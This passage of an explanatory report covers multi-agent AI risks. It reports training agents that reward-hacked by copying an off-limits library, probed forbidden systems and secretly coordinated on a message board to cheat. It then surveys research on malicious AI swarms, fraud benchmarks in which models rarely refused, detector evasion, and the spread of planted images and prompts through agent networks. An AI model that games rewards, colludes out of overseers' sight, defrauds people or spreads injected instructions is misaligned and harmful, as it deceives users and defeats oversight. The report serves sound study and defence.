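The agents started looking for ways to cheat because of reward hacking, which means getting a high score by a route that the designers did not intend. When OpenAI reviewed the training of the models involved, it found that it had sometimes rewarded this behavior. In one task, an agent that had to recreate a software library without seeing the original found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a reward. Attempts to probe off-limits systems also became more common during one of the internal research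 model's training runs. In ExploitGym, the agents that could reason for longest were the most likely to end up on the message board.

But an agent pursuing only a high score for itself would have had little reason to help hundreds of others, since it could have waited for them to find a way to cheat and then used it. The agents also knew that their budgets would run out, which usually undermines cooperation based on future rewards. Wijk and colleagues looked for agents free-riding on the others' work and did not notice any.

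OpenAI attributes the cooperation to training its leading models to work in teams. An agent can hand parts of its task to subagents, and they exchange information through an official collaboration tool. OpenAI believes that the habit carried over to situations where the tool was switched off. During training, agents sometimes found notes in shared systems, inferred that other agents were present and started collaborating with them. Over the training run that OpenAI examined, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as sharing data that agents were not supposed to share, rose sharply.

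This would explain why so many agents accepted work from a stranger, but the evidence comes from OpenAI's own review, and Wijk and colleagues could not examine the training. A comparison of the two models offers a little support. Sol accounted for about 10% of the transcripts that OpenAI selected because the agents had used the board (122 of 1,196), but only about 5% of the attackers. Sol agents may therefore have joined less readily than agents running on the internal research model, although they may also have been active at different times. Anderson suggests finding out whether Anthropic trains its models similarly, since Anthropic's agents also coordinated without permission.

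Participation jumped from about 20% to over 90% just after an agent posted a method that worked. Peer influence is a plausible explanation, since some agents cited their peers as a reason to continue. But hundreds of agents with the same goal might have adopted the method even without knowing that anyone else was using it. Separating the two explanations would require agents that saw the method but did not know others were using it, and the incident provides no such comparison.

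The agents on the board were also an unusual group because, as Anderson points out, an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat. The 90% figure is therefore weak evidence of how the other tens of thousands of agents would have responded to the same messages.

Human decisions determined how much time the group had to develop. OpenAI staff saw signs of the board in May and again on June 27, and by July 5 they knew that somebody had taken over the package store. Von Arx and colleagues also recorded visits to the wiki from internet addresses linked to OpenAI, beginning on June 21, and the agents' edits stopped almost completely a day later. If OpenAI stopped the edits, some of its staff knew more than two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face that agents were using public websites to cheat. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals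 could have led to a faster response. It estimates that the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

The delay probably affected the agents' behaviour too. OpenAI was still training the internal research model while the first message board and the unintended internet access existed. The agents that rebuilt the board on July 8 ran on that model, so shutting down the first board in May might have changed what they had learned to do.

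## Agent swarms that deceive people online

Mythos 5 used its fake identities on a single software maintainer. A swarm of AI-run accounts could use the same tactic on the public to change people's beliefs or take their money.

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents with five properties:

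- They keep lasting identities and memories.
- They pursue shared goals while varying their tone and content.
- They adapt in real time to engagement, to the platform and to people's replies.
- They need little human oversight.
- They can work across several platforms.

In older bot networks, an operator wrote a message and hundreds of accounts repeated it on a schedule. This made the networks easy to find, because independent people rarely post the same words at the same time. Language models had begun to change this by 2023, when researchers discovered "fox8", a network of more than a thousand bots that promoted cryptocurrency scams with AI-generated posts (News Arena India, 2026).

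Suppose a box maker uses AI agents to run 200 accounts on a trade forum to damage a competitor. One account, which has posted as a bakery owner for six months, mentions that the competitor's boxes arrived damp. A second account, posing as a warehouse manager, replies that the same thing happened there. When a real reader doubts the story, a third account answers the objection. The agents then post more of the complaints that attract the most replies, wording each post differently.

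Many campaigns that use AI fall short of a fully autonomous swarm. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026), a study of the risk in Africa, ranks campaigns by how autonomous the AI is. At the lowest level, people use AI to write or translate posts. At the second, people direct a set of distinct AI personas. At the third, the agents change their own messages and targets with less supervision, and at the fourth they also revise the campaign's intermediate goals. In October 2026, the study found no clear evidence of fully autonomous swarms running influence campaigns at scale. It predicts that mixed teams of people and AI will come first.

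### How false agreement persuades

People judge a claim partly by how many others seem to believe it. This is sensible if the others made up their minds separately, but fifty accounts run by one operator provide no more evidence than one account. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues call the false appearance of agreement that such accounts create "synthetic consensus". They think it is especially persuasive when it seems to bridge political divides, since a reader who sees the same view from both sides has less reason to suspect a partisan motive.

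Likes and comments can also create an impression of widespread agreement. In one simulated attack, a few malicious agents upvoted a false post and then commented that many people believed it. Votes also affect what a platform recommends, so real readers see the post more often and may add their own support. If they do, removing the fake accounts won't remove all of the apparent agreement.

Agent swarms can influence people who never see their posts. Only about 36% of people in the International Telecommunication Union's Africa region used the internet in 2025, but they include many of the journalists, officials and teachers who shape national debate. In their study of Africa, Schroeder and colleagues warn that a manufactured opinion could spread from these people to radio and word of mouth, losing any clues to its origin. A correction posted online might not reach the people who hear the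 opinion this way.

### Coalitions with and without a leader

Agents need very little organisation to support one another in this way. *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi et al., 2025) simulated a social network in which ten operators promoted a political candidate and a hashtag to 40 ordinary users. In the first version, the operators knew only their goal. In the second, they also knew who their teammates were, and in the third, they held regular strategy discussions.

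When operators knew only the goal, 82% of their re-shares were of one another's posts. This rose to 96% when they knew their teammates and was 94% when they discussed strategy. Ordinary users re-shared each operator's post an average of 0.75 times in the goal-only version, 1.02 times when operators knew their teammates and 1.19 times with strategy discussions, so knowing the teammates produced more than half of the total gain. The audience did not become more diverse, and each version ran only three times. USC Viterbi's *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns* (2026) reports that the researchers later found consistent results with 500 agents.

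Ren, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *When Autonomy Goes Rogue*, tested whether a coalition does better with a leader. They placed 100 malicious agents among 900 ordinary ones, mainly using the small model Qwen2.5-7B. On average, each agent had a 2% chance of acting at each step, so about two malicious and 18 ordinary agents were active at a time.

The experiment had two settings. On a social network, the malicious agents spread false news stories. In an online shop, they posed as buyers and sellers and used tactics such as fake reviews to help dishonest sellers. In a centralised coalition, a leader followed the group's progress and told active members what to promote. In a decentralised coalition, members could recognise one another's posts and decided for themselves whether to help.

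Ren and colleagues measured harm on the social network by the likes, reposts and approving comments that ordinary users gave to malicious posts, and harm in the shop by the dishonest sellers' sales, revenue and profit. Over ten repetitions, the decentralised coalition consistently did more harm in both settings. The paper shows the difference in graphs with 95% confidence intervals but does not state its size in the text.

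The spread of misinformation also depended on the size of the coalition. A single malicious agent reduced it, perhaps because the recommendation system kept promoting the same few posts at the expense of others. With more than ten agents, misinformation spread much further, although each additional agent eventually added less.

Ren and colleagues attribute the decentralised coalition's advantage to its agents' more varied behaviour. Agents under a leader behaved alike, while agents without one tried different tactics and learned from one another. Two further tests fit this explanation, because harm fell when agents could not review their own results and when they could not read their partners' conclusions. Teams also did worse under a manager in Wang and colleagues' experiments on long tasks.

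But the simulation tested only one kind of leader, a small model that broadcast instructions to the group. A more capable leader could give members different tasks. Orlando's operators did slightly better on most measures when they planned together, so the evidence for variety is stronger than the evidence against planning. Both simulations also used language models to play the public, so researchers can use them to compare two coalitions under the same conditions, but not to establish how many real people either one would deceive.

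### When the simulated platforms intervened

Ren and colleagues' results are less discouraging than their conclusion that traditional interventions fail because malicious agents adapt. Halfway through some runs, the platform put a warning on every malicious post or product. Misinformation then spread more slowly and the dishonest sellers' profits stopped growing, although no real platform could label everything so accurately. Advising ordinary users in advance to check their sources helped less.

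The agents responded to the warnings by writing many more new posts and wording them more carefully. They also adapted when the platform began banning accounts that a GPT-4 detector classified as malicious. The detector's accuracy fell from 94.7% at the second check to 91.3% at the tenth, and the share of malicious agents it caught also fell.

Accuracy is a poor measure here, since a detector that labelled everyone innocent would be 90% accurate on the original population. The agents also had help adapting, because after each round of bans the survivors received a prompt with a description of what the banned agents had done and an instruction to avoid similar behaviour. The experiment therefore shows that agents can follow an instruction to blend in, but not that they would choose to do so without one.

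### A benchmark for fraud

Several of the same researchers then studied fraud, where success is easier to define because the victim either pays or doesn't. *When AI Agents Collude Online* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark with 2,800 fraudulent posts covering 28 kinds of fraud, from bad investments to fake charities. Ten fraudster agents attract attention in public, build trust in private messages and finally ask for money. They can also talk privately with each other. Their targets are 100 ordinary users simulated by Qwen-2.5-32B.

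The benchmark counts both the share of private conversations that end in fraud and the share of all users who lose money. These are some of the results for different models in the role of the fraudsters:

| Fraudsters' model | Conversations that ended in fraud | Users defrauded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 11% | 4% |
| o4-mini | 44% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 46% | 11% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 64% | 17% |
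| DeepSeek-R1 | 60% | 41% |

More capable models generally defrauded more users, and almost none of the models refused the task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did slightly better than DeepSeek-R1 in conversation but reached far fewer victims. DeepSeek-R1's agents were much more active in public, writing 1,548 comments to GPT-4o's 193, and they supported one another's posts. Qwen-2.5-72B wrote more posts than DeepSeek-R1 but defrauded only 2% of users, so activity alone was not enough to defraud many people.

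To measure the effect of collusion, Ren and colleagues stopped the DeepSeek-R1 agents from sharing information and planning in private. The share of users defrauded fell from 41% to 17%, and the share of successful conversations fell from 60% to 35%. DeepSeek-R1 also succeeded more often when conversations could run longer, in 11% of those limited to five rounds and 60% of those allowed up to 40.

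Ten DeepSeek-V3 fraudsters defrauded 12 of 100 users (12%), 15 of 200 (7.5%) and 7 of 500 (1.4%). Much of the fall in the rate reflects the limited number of people ten fraudsters can talk to.

The team tested three defences against DeepSeek-V3:

| Defence | Conversations that ended in fraud | Users defrauded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 15% |
| Warnings on posts and in private chats | 50% | 10% |
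| A monitor that bans suspicious accounts | 7% | 3% |
| All users warn one another about fraud | 12.5% | 2% |

The rise from 46% to 50% may be due to chance, though Ren and colleagues see it as a sign that the fraudsters adapted to warnings. The rates are consistent with a sample of about two dozen conversations, and in a sample that small, one more success would account for the difference. The apparent benefit of warnings is also uncertain, because DeepSeek-V3 defrauded 11%, 12% and 15% of users in different runs with no defence.

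The other two defences had much larger effects. The monitor caught about three quarters of the fraudsters without banning any ordinary users, though a real platform has many accounts that advertise aggressively but legally. Warnings between users worked almost as well when only half of them took part. More capable targets were also harder to deceive. When DeepSeek-V3 played the public as well as the fraudsters, only 1% of users lost money.

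### Campaigns in 2025 and 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes the clearest real case of AI directing social media accounts. A professional operation that sold political influence used Claude to write posts and to decide when its bots would comment on, like or re-share real users' posts. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, the bots' personas were active on Facebook and X and sought sustained engagement instead of viral posts. The operation resembled a swarm in that it maintained lasting identities across several platforms, but its clients chose the political aims.

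Other campaigns used AI for narrower jobs. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes China-linked accounts that invented American and Chinese immigrant personas and asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage interactions on several platforms. They also used ChatGPT to polish their work reports, which suggests that people were still running the operation. PC Gamer's *OpenAI says it busted a shadowy Chinese operation* says the operation achieved "basically nothing".

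OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes operators who promoted a supposed research institute and its index of national "sovereignty", which favoured Russia. They used ChatGPT to write posts and comments, but most of the institute's apparent authority came from copied articles. Of 36 articles that OpenAI checked, 34 came from elsewhere on the internet, some with the wrong author. Typical posts got few views, though the campaign's Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI placed the campaign at the lower end of the third category on an impact scale, meaning that it used several platforms and showed some signs of reaching real audiences.

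Political Wire's *Russian Bots Manipulate View Counts On Fake Videos* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that Russian operators used bots before the US midterm elections in November 2026 to inflate the view counts of fake posts, including AI-generated videos of celebrities attacking Democrats. The bots did not need to hold a conversation to do this. Because bots can inflate view counts, a high count is weak evidence that a campaign reached people.

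Chatbots can also make a false claim seem credible by repeating it. On October 20, a video that was probably AI-generated falsely accused the Texas Senate candidate James Talarico of misconduct. Google's and Microsoft's AI tools then repeated falsehoods from the video, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. Readers who distrust anonymous accounts may still believe a chatbot that repeats those accounts' claims.

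None of these cases demonstrates all five properties of a swarm, and none comes with a measurement of changed opinions or votes.

### Does more content mean more influence?

Sceptics argue that governments could already pay people to write propaganda, and that the hard part was getting strangers to notice it and change their minds. In the best-known example, the Russian Internet Research Agency's 2016 campaign on Twitter, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout.

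Recent campaigns give little reason to think AI has solved this problem. Spamouflage, a long-running network probably linked to China, posed as American voters again in October 2026. Darren Linvill, who studies such campaigns at Clemson University, saw "no chance it tips the balance in any real political conversation", according to ABC News' *Graphika finds China-linked Spamouflage accounts posing as US voters on X* (2026).

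Schroeder and colleagues reply that the 2016 campaign was limited not only by a lack of interest but also by its human operators, who were expensive and slow and could try only a few approaches. A swarm could test many messages and hold a separate conversation with each reader. Language models have shifted deep-seated beliefs in laboratory experiments, but the participants had agreed to give their attention, which a swarm would first have to get.

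Luca Luceri, one of Orlando's co-authors, says in the USC Information Sciences Institute's *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns* that such campaigns are "already technically possible". His claim addresses whether agents can coordinate, but not whether they would persuade anyone.

Larger simulations do not settle the question either. In *IO Factory*, Olejnik, Dong and colleagues (2026) ran campaigns by 1,000 operators among 10,000 simulated citizens. Compared with matching runs without operators, the campaigns moved average beliefs by 0.13 to 0.34 points on a 0-to-10 scale. But the researchers had to choose a formula for how each post a citizen saw changed their beliefs. It multiplied several factors, including the post's persuasiveness as judged by a language model and the citizen's trust in its source. Different settings would have given a different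 result, and the researchers state that their figures do not estimate real persuasion.

Some harms need little or no persuasion. Linvill considers Spamouflage more effective at harassing members of the Chinese diaspora than at changing American opinion, and a swarm could keep up such abuse day and night. Fraud can also be profitable at success rates too low to matter much in politics. If a political campaign reaches 100,000 people and influences one in a thousand, it gains 100 votes, which would rarely decide a national election. With the same reach and success rate, a fraudster who takes $1,000 from each victim makes $100,000.

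The record so far favours the sceptics on political effects, but it includes only campaigns that were caught, which may be the clumsier ones. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that operators may use different models at different stages, so one AI company may see only part of a campaign. It would see nothing of a swarm run entirely on an open model on the operator's own computers.

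### What platforms could do

Platforms could look for coordination instead of judging whether each post is true. In Orlando's simulation, the operators' posts had an average similarity of about 0.9, where 1 means identical, compared with about 0.6 for ordinary users. The operators also re-shared the same posts much more often. But nobody had told the operators to avoid detection, and a swarm that varied its wording and timing would be harder to detect this way.

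Genuine movements also coordinate, often in sudden bursts, so a strict detector could silence real protesters. It might make more mistakes in African languages with little training and testing data. Enforcement can provoke retaliation. After Facebook suspended government-linked accounts during Uganda's 2021 election, the government blocked access to Facebook.

Platforms have a financial reason to do too little about swarms, because fake accounts inflate the engagement figures that bring in advertising. Schroeder and colleagues therefore propose outside audits and rules that stop platforms from earning money from swarm content. They acknowledge that a government could misuse such powers to punish platforms selectively. They also suggest optional labels for posts that probably come from a swarm, but a swarm could file false reports to get its opponents labelled.

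Proof of personhood would require account holders to show that they are real people, ideally without revealing their identities. This would make it harder to forge the identities used in a Sybil attack. However, millions of people online have no official identification, biometric checks threaten privacy, and attackers can hijack verified accounts. Requiring real names would endanger dissidents and whistleblowers. Schroeder and colleagues favour letting verified people post anonymously, with periodic checks and perhaps a small fee. At a dollar a month, 1,000 accounts would cost $12,000 a year, which would deter a small-scale spammer but not a government.

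Even a perfect check that every account belongs to a real person would not stop people from posting what an AI system writes for them. In this "cyborg propaganda", activists, influencers or ordinary supporters choose from AI-written messages and publish them under their own names. Every account would pass the check, and the campaign would still look like independent agreement.

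## The mathematics of spread through a network

A false claim can start with a swarm that plants it in many places at once, or with one agent's mistake. Either way, its reach depends on how many other agents repeat it. The simplest models of this kind of spread come from the study of infectious disease.

### The basic contagion model

Let r be the share of agents that hold a claim. Each holder passes it on to b others per round, on average, and meets them at random. A share r of those agents already hold the claim, so only the remaining 1 − r are new converts, and r grows at the rate

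b·r·(1 − r).

If one agent out of N holds the claim at the start, half of them will hold it after ln(N − 1)/b rounds. With b = 1, that is about 7 rounds for 1,000 agents and only twice as many, about 14, for a million.

Agents also drop claims, because they forget them or somebody corrects them. If this happens at rate g, then r grows at

b·r·(1 − r) − g·r.

While r is close to zero, this is roughly (b − g)·r, so the claim dies out if g is at least b. Otherwise it spreads until gains and losses balance, at r = 1 − g/b. With b = 1, correcting holders at a rate of 0.2 leaves 80% of agents holding the claim, and even a rate of 0.9 leaves 10%. The model assumes that a corrected agent can fall for the same claim again.

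The ratio b/g is the reproduction number, R, which is how many agents a single holder convinces before it drops the claim, if no other agent holds it yet. A claim spreads widely only if R is above 1. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) gives a simpler formula for AI agents, R = k·p, where k is the number of agents that read each message and p is the chance that a reader follows the message and passes it on. On a forum where every agent reads every post, k is N − 1. If p is 2%, R is about 0.4 with 20 agents and about 20 with 1,000 agents. A claim that dies out in a small test could therefore spread through a large deployment of the same model.

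*Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) applies this mathematics to unsafe behaviour and adds the chance of a first case. Suppose that each decision has a 1 in 100,000 chance of starting an unsafe strategy. A developer who tests 1,000 decisions will almost certainly see nothing wrong, but 100,000 decisions have a 63% chance of producing at least one case. If R is 0.5, each first case leads to a chain of two cases on average, including the first. If R is 0.9, the average chain is ten cases. If R is above 1, a single case can spread to much of the population.

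### The Agent Smith simulation

*Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) used a contagion model to study AI agents that can process images. In each round, the agents form random pairs, and one member of each pair questions the other. The questioner picks an image from its memory and sends it to its partner, which stores it. The researchers altered an image so that agents storing it would keep picking it and produce a harmful message.

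Let c be the share of agents that carry the image, β the chance that a carrier infects a clean partner when it asks the question, and γ the chance that a carrier recovers in a given round. The paper's equation is

dc/dt = β·c·(1 − c)/2 − γ·c.

This is the basic model with b = β/2 and g = γ. β is halved because only half of the agents ask questions in any round. The infection dies out if β is at most 2γ. Otherwise, the infected share of agents settles at 1 − 2γ/β.

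Gu and colleagues ran the simulation with up to a million copies of LLaVA-1.5, a small open model. Almost all of the million agents were producing the harmful message after 27 to 31 rounds. To save computing time, the researchers started this run with the image in 1,024 agents instead of one. According to their formula, starting with one agent would have taken about 14 more rounds even with perfect transmission, which is still fast for a million agents.

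Agents recovered only when the image dropped out of their memory. In one setting, cutting the memory from ten images to two reduced the share of agents infected at round 16 from 78% to 54%. Ordinary prompt injections, which hide written instructions in a text or image, infected none of 256 agents. The threshold gives defenders a target, since quarantine and verification can both be seen as ways to raise γ or lower β. Gu and colleagues did not establish how to reach it in practice.

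Later studies have also found that attacks spread widely in more realistic simulations. In *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), personal assistants had private memories and affected one another only through the files their users exchanged. In the larger simulations, an attack reached 60% to 80% of the agents running GPT-5.6 Luna, passing through chains of up to eight assistants.

*AgentWorm* (2026) projects that an attack could reach most agents. The projection combines the attack's success rate on individual agents with an assumed network in which each agent has five contacts per round. If operators clean up 5% of infected agents per round, R is between 21 and 32, and at least 95% of agents stay infected. If they clean up half, the same formula gives roughly 35% to 60%. The result therefore depends heavily on the cleanup rate, which nobody has measured.

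None of these studies observed an outbreak in systems that people use, and Wu and colleagues say their experiments don't demonstrate one. The message board at OpenAI grew quickly, but many of its users were already looking for help, so its growth is not a clear example of contagion.

### Why claims differ from germs

Unlike a person exposed to a germ, an agent exposed to a claim can compare it with what it already knows, consider the source and look at who else believes it. In *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026) measured these influences by giving a small Qwen model a forecast of the next day's temperature in Boston and telling it how many of its ten peers had accepted the forecast. The model had a 50% chance of accepting a plausible forecast after three endorsements from expert peers or about nine from unreliable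 ones. Agents instructed to be credulous accepted it after one endorsement, and those instructed to be sceptical never did.

Spread that needs support from several sources is called complex contagion. To see how it changes the mathematics, suppose that an agent adopts a claim only if two randomly chosen contacts both hold it. The chance of that is r², so r grows at

b·r²·(1 − r) − g·r.

With b = 1 and g = 0.09, this is positive only when r is between 10% and 90%. A claim held by 5% of agents dies out, while one held by 15% grows until it reaches 90%. In the basic model, with the same rate of correction, a claim that starts with one agent would spread to 91% of agents.

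The need for confirmation protects the group from claims with few supporters, but it also makes a widespread claim hard to remove. Correction has to push the share of believers back below 10%, or the claim will recover. Banerjee and Moghaddas found a stronger form of this effect in simulations of 30 agents. They added permanent believers until the whole group agreed, then removed them, and the agreement persisted. The gap between the pressure needed to establish a belief and the pressure needed to keep it was widest for the least plausible claims.

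Claims also differ from germs in that an agent can be right to pick one up from others. If five buyers have each had trouble with a box maker, a sixth should take notice. But even agents that reason perfectly about what others have done can all end up wrong.

### How sensible agents agree on a mistake

Suppose buying agents must decide, one after another, whether a new box maker is reliable. Before any evidence, the maker is equally likely to be reliable or unreliable. Each agent has private evidence that points to the right answer 70% of the time, and can see earlier agents' decisions but not their evidence. An agent that finds the two answers equally likely flips a coin. This is the model in Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*.

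The first agent follows its own evidence. The second can work out what that evidence was. If its own evidence agrees, it makes the same choice, and if not, the two pieces cancel out and it flips a coin. This leaves three possibilities:

| First two decisions | Probability |
|---|---|
| Both right | 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.3/2) = 0.595 |
| Both wrong | 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7/2) = 0.195 |
| One right, one wrong | 0.21 |

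If the first two agents agree, the third should copy them regardless of its own evidence. Suppose that both rejected the box maker but the third agent's evidence is favourable. The first rejection cancels out that evidence, and the second is still evidence against the box maker, because it was more likely to come from unfavourable evidence than from a coin flip. The third agent is then 57% sure that the box maker is unreliable, so it rejects too. Because it would have rejected either way, later agents can't infer its evidence from its decision. The fourth agent is therefore in the same position, as is every agent after it, and the result is called an information cascade.

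If the first two disagree, their decisions cancel out and the third agent starts afresh. The chance that the group eventually settles on the wrong answer is therefore

0.195 / (0.595 + 0.195) ≈ 24.7%.

A single agent would be wrong 30% of the time, and a thousand agents deciding in sequence do little better. If 101 agents instead pooled their evidence and went with the majority, they would be wrong less than once in 10,000 decisions. Together, the agents have enough information to get the right answer, but almost all of it stays private when they decide in sequence.

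In theory, such a cascade is fragile. A perfect reasoner knows that only the first two matching decisions carried information, so it is about 75% confident whether it sees two rejections or a thousand. One public test of the boxes with 90% accuracy would be enough to reverse the group's decision.

Language models may not discount the followers in this way. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026), 168,480 agents based on 13 models recommended unfamiliar songs, with or without seeing how many recommendations each song already had. For every model, when the counts were visible and songs were listed by popularity, the first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later popularity better than its appeal to independent agents did. The groups were also worse at correcting themselves than people in an earlier experiment with the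 same design, although more capable models herded less. However, the experiment measured copying rather than error, because taste in songs has no right answer.

### Counting one source five times

An agent may see five reports that a box maker is unreliable, when four of them only repeat the first. Suppose again that the chances are even to begin with and that one report is right 70% of the time. The first report makes the odds 0.7 to 0.3, or 7 to 3. If the reports were independent, each would multiply the odds by 7/3, and five would give

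(7/3)⁵ ≈ 69 to 1,

which is a confidence of 98.6%. But the four repetitions add nothing, so the correct figure is still 70%. An agent that double counts would expect to be wrong about once in 70 cases and would actually be wrong in 30% of them.

In a network, a claim can come back to the agent that started it. For example, one agent at a food company notes in a shared file that a box maker might be unreliable. A second agent lowers the box maker's rating because of the note, and a third cites the rating in a report. When the first agent reads the report, the low rating looks like confirmation of its guess, although the rating was based on that guess.

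*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) tested whether models treat copies of a report as independent confirmation, using false claims about invented people. When the number of identical news reports went from one to three, the share of claims that Llama 3.2 accepted rose from 6% to 71%, and phi4's share rose from 21% to 90%. Ten copies persuaded these models less than three did, so they were not simply counting reports. Telling them that all the copies came from one wire story made no clear difference, whereas Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted none of the claims once it had been told. Metales and colleagues also found near-copies at other outlets for 19% of 200,000 real news articles.

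Many reports are only partly independent of each other. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) gave models three reports from each of two sources and varied how strongly one source's reports were correlated. If that source's three reports agree, they should count as three independent reports when the correlation is 0, about 1.7 when it is 0.3, and one when it is 1. Claude Haiku 5.5 gave fully correlated reports the weight of 2.9 independent ones. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol were almost exactly right, but the prompt stated the correlation, which an agent on the box market would have to guess.

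One remedy is to tell agents to count each source only once. Shao and colleagues found that this instruction made Haiku more accurate when the correlation between reports was high. When the reports were independent, it made both Haiku and Opus less accurate, because they followed it and discarded good evidence.

### Hubs, shortcuts and clusters

In the basic model, every agent can meet every other, but real agents have a limited set of contacts. If 1,000 agents are arranged in a ring and each talks only to its two neighbors, a claim needs 500 rounds to reach the far side, even if every agent passes it on. If each agent instead has ten contacts chosen at random, most agents are about three steps away, since 10³ = 1,000. Adding a few long-distance links to a ring can also greatly shorten the paths across it.

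Hubs, which are agents with many contacts, make it easier for a claim to take off. Take a network of 100 agents, of which 90 have two contacts each and 10 have twenty. The hubs are only 10% of the agents but hold 200 of the 380 ends of links, so a claim that follows a random link reaches a hub 53% of the time. A hub can then pass it to 19 others, and an ordinary agent to just one. The average is

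(200 × 19 + 180 × 1)/380 ≈ 10.5.

If the same links were spread evenly, each agent would have 3.8 contacts and could pass the claim to only 2.8 others. For R to exceed 1, each attempt to pass it on would then need at least a 36% chance of success, whereas a chance of less than 10% is enough in the network with hubs.

An attacker who controls the hubs can also more easily change what a group has already agreed on. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, simulated 10,000 agents that had settled on a word for something, using response patterns taken from four language models. They then added agents that always insisted on a different word. In the network with the largest hubs, the median share of insistent agents needed to change the convention was 3% if they were the hubs, 16% if they were placed at random and 35% if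 they had the fewest contacts. For most of the models, the convention was harder to change in groups where any agent could meet any other than in groups connected by a network, so tests that ignore the network may overstate a group's resistance.

Shortcuts matter less when agents need to hear a claim from several sources before accepting it. Suppose that each agent in a ring knows the two nearest agents on either side and needs to hear a claim from two of them. If two neighbours hold the claim, the next agent along hears it from both and accepts it, and the claim spreads around the ring in this way. A long-distance link provides only one source, which isn't enough. If all the links were random, few agents would know both of the original holders, and the claim would probably stop spreading. *Emergent Directedness in Social Contagion* (2025) points out that path length and most other standard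 measures assume that one contact is enough.

Banerjee and Moghaddas's simulations fit this pattern. In borderline cases, a claim reached an average of 67% of agents in tightly clustered networks and 43% in nearly random networks with the same number of links. A company that divides its agents into close-knit teams may therefore slow rumours that spread from a single contact but help those that need confirmation.

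Theories of complex contagion usually assume that an agent responds either to the number of contacts that hold a claim or to their share. Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, found that both matter. They asked a small Mistral model whether it would share a political post after some of its contacts had done so. When 2 of 10 contacts had shared the post, the model shared it at most 1% of the time, but when 20 of 100 had, it did so between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post. An agent with 20 contacts had a 50% chance of sharing after about six of them (30%) had, while a hub with 152 contacts reached that chance after 12 to 18 (about 8% to 12%) had.

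Using these measurements, Baumann and Starnini could predict how far a post would spread in networks of 1,000 agents. Predictions that ignored how many contacts each agent had were wrong, and the errors grew when some agents had many more contacts than others. Sharing a post is easier than believing it, and the prompt told the model to maximise engagement.

### What language-model agents change

These models treat agents as separate individuals, but many real agents are copies of one language model. If copies all misread the same document, a false claim can start in many places without any contact between the agents. When 10% of a million agents begin with the claim, it reaches half of them in about 2 rounds in the basic model, instead of 14. The cascade model also assumes that each agent has independent evidence. If the agents all draw the same conclusion from one source, the group is wrong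 whenever the first agent is, which is 30% of the time instead of 24.7%. Using different language models helps only partly, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that they share many mistakes.

An average R can also understate the danger. Suppose every copy rejects the same 19 claims out of 20 but accepts and repeats the twentieth. The average chance of passing on a claim is 5%, so with ten contacts R appears to be 0.5, which seems safe. But R is 10 for the claim that works, and an attacker can keep trying claims until it finds that one. In *Mind Viruses* (2026), some planted ideas failed to get past the first agent while others survived ten hand-offs.

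Finally, an agent's claim can outlast the agent in a shared environment. Suppose that a false entry in a company's supplier file convinces agents at a rate s, even if they never talk to one another. With b = 0, the share that hold the claim settles where s·(1 − r) = g·r, or

r = s/(s + g).

If s is 0.05 and g is 0.2, a fifth of the agents will believe the entry at any time, however often somebody corrects them. The share falls to zero only after somebody corrects the file.

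## Experiments on the spread of false claims and cheating

The contagion models depend on how readily agents accept what others tell them and how often they pass it on. Researchers have measured both for particular AI models and tasks. They have also found that agents can pick up ways of cheating and even goals from one another.

### Claims that change on the way

A claim can become false without anyone lying. For their 2025 report, Hammond and colleagues had a language model rewrite news articles several times in different styles, then tested whether a model could still answer questions about the original. Correct answers fell from 96% to under 60% after eight rewrites. If every rewrite lost the same share of the facts, that share was only about 6%, since

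0.96 × 0.94⁸ ≈ 0.59.

An agent that compared its version only with the previous one would notice little wrong. These were old models, and newer ones probably lose less.

In 2024, Ju and colleagues modified one agent's model so that it held a false belief and argued for it persuasively. Other agents began to repeat the falsehood, and because they saved their conversations for later use, it could go on influencing them after the discussion ended. In the same year, Lee and Tiwari showed that an attacker could plant an instruction that agents would copy to one another, so the attacker needed to reach only one member of a group.

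*Mind Viruses* tracked planted ideas along longer chains of agents. Two agents exchanged messages, then lost all memory of the meeting except what they had written in their files. An agent that had taken up the idea then met a new agent, and so on for up to ten hand-offs. Some ideas changed a great deal along the way. A call for AI rights became a vaguer promise to treat other minds as real, and a message about American dominance became a note about the software the agents ran on. Some of these messages spread just as well after losing their original meaning, so a monitor that searched for the original claim would miss them.

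### How more contact can protect the truth

Nakamura and colleagues found a case in which short paths between agents seem to have helped the truth more than the false claim. In the simplest contagion models, by contrast, short paths help a false claim by letting it reach everyone sooner.

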